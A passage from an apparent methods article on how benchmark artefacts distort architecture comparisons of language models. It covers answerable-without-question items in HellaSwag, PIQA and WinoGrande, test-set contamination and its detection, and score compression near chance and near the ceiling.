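According to the same audit, 85.1% of HellaSwag's questions have wrong endings that are implausible in themselves, such as a list of seat materials that names vinyl four times. A model can reject such an ending without knowing how the scene began. Chizhov and colleagues tested this by deleting the scene and scoring only the endings. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% with the scenes and about 47% without them, while random guessing would score 25%.

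They also tested Gemma 3 12B on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | With the question | Without the question | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 79.2% | 64.6% | 25% |
| PIQA | 86.4% | 77.1% | 50% |
| WinoGrande | 58.9% | 49.8% | 50% |

When the question is removed, the model keeps about three quarters of its lead over chance on HellaSwag and PIQA. The PIQA result is consistent with the 13-point drop under PMI scoring. Accuracy on WinoGrande falls to chance because the options are only two names from the sentence.

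Answers that can be guessed without the question add no noise, but they make a lead harder to interpret. A model's score is what it achieves without the question plus what it gains from reading it, and a lead can come from either part. An architecture that is good at recognising fluent text could win on HellaSwag without understanding scenes better. This could favour Mamba-type linear models, which have an early advantage in predicting text. Guessable answers also make the comparison less sensitive to differences in how the models use the prompt. Researchers can separate the two parts with one extra run that leaves out the questions, then compare how much each model gains from reading them.

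### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies, are in the training data. It is a serious problem when readers compare models from different developers, whose data may contain different numbers of leaked questions. Two architectures trained on the same text share the same leaked questions, so most of the effect on their scores cancels when they are compared.

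Even when two models train on the same leaked test questions, the leak can bias the comparison towards the architecture that memorises better. Suppose 5% of a test's questions leaked, raising one model's accuracy on them by 30 points and the other's by 20. The first model gains an extra 0.5 points on the whole test, which is comparable to many published leads. If linear models store more per parameter, leaks would favour them. More seeds would not remove the bias, because every run would train on the same leaked questions.

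*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers deliberately added test material to pretraining data. Models benefited more when they were larger and when the material appeared more often. Comparing architectures at equal size and on the same data holds both factors constant.

The size of the leak differs between benchmarks. According to *WinoWhat*, 1.1% of WinoGrande's validation questions (about 14) appeared online or in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, between December 2020 and October 2023. Even if a model that normally scores 60% got all of them right, its score would rise by about 0.4 points.

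HellaSwag is more exposed to contamination, because about 68% of its validation questions come from WikiHow articles, which training data collected from the web may well contain. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that contamination explains why models can answer without seeing the scene, since questions that resemble HellaSwag's training set were no easier to answer this way. That check doesn't cover the WikiHow articles themselves.

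Light contamination is hard to detect from a model's behaviour. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) tested programs that try to tell memorised questions from unseen ones on WinoGrande, MMLU, PIQA and HellaSwag. The programs were almost perfect when contamination was heavy but poor when it was light. High accuracy doesn't prove a leak either. *Hubble* (2025) inserted questions from the same four benchmarks into pretraining data, and its models also did well on some questions that had not been inserted.

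*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged an average of 72.5% of its sampled MMLU questions as memorised by six frontier models. The flags include partial matches, which a capable model might produce without having seen the question. The result is also weak evidence about base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on a known corpus. Researchers training such models can search the corpus for the test questions, leave out any they find, and report the gap again. When they don't have such a corpus, *BenchMarker* (2026) provides a toolkit that uses web searches and language models to flag possible leaks, shortcuts and badly written questions.

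### Scores near chance and near the ceiling

A test separates two models best when both know about half the answers. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, so that its accuracy is 25% + 75% × *k*. A common assumption in the theory of exams is that *k* follows an S-shaped curve as ability θ rises:

$$k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

The table shows how a small improvement in ability, a rise of 0.2 in θ, changes the score from three starting points. The last column shows how many questions a test would need to detect the improvement, relative to the middle row.

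| Share known | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% to 6.0% | 28.8% to 29.5% | 0.8 | 20 times as many |
| 50.0% to 55.0% | 62.5% to 66.2% | 3.7 | – |
| 95.0% to 95.9% | 96.3% to 96.9% | 0.7 | 5 times as many |

The gap between models' scores shrinks about equally near chance and near the maximum. It is harder to detect near chance because sampling error stays large there, while it shrinks near the maximum.

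Both effects bias a comparison towards a tie, and the remaining noise can then produce a small gap in either direction. The two-step birth-year test is an example at the bottom of the scale. An example at the top is the needle-in-a-haystack test, where a linear model and a Transformer both score close to 100% although they differ by 30 points on ordinary facts.

Conversely, a gap in scores can exaggerate the difference in what two models know when one has just risen above chance and the other has not, as with the letter-format MMLU scores of Nvidia's Transformer and Mamba.

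Saturation, where most models score near the top, is mainly a problem for stronger models. In 2024, Hugging Face replaced HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC on its leaderboard because of saturation, contamination and errors in the questions (*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*). An 8B base model that scores around 60% on MMLU still has plenty of room to improve, though faulty questions lower the best achievable score, probably to several points below 100%.

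The same article gives an example of how near-chance scores distort an average. Model A scores 0% on a test with written answers and 52% on a test with two options, while model B scores 10% and 40%. A has the higher raw average, 26% to 25%, although both models are guessing on the two-option test and only B can answer any of the written questions. Hugging Face rescales the scores so that both two-option results count as roughly zero, which puts B ahead.

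The rescaling formula, applied strictly, turns B's 40% into −20%. This doubles the effect of B's unlucky guesses, so A stays ahead, 2% to −5%. Researchers can avoid the problem by leaving out tests on which neither model clearly beats chance, as long as they exclude the same tests for every model they compare.
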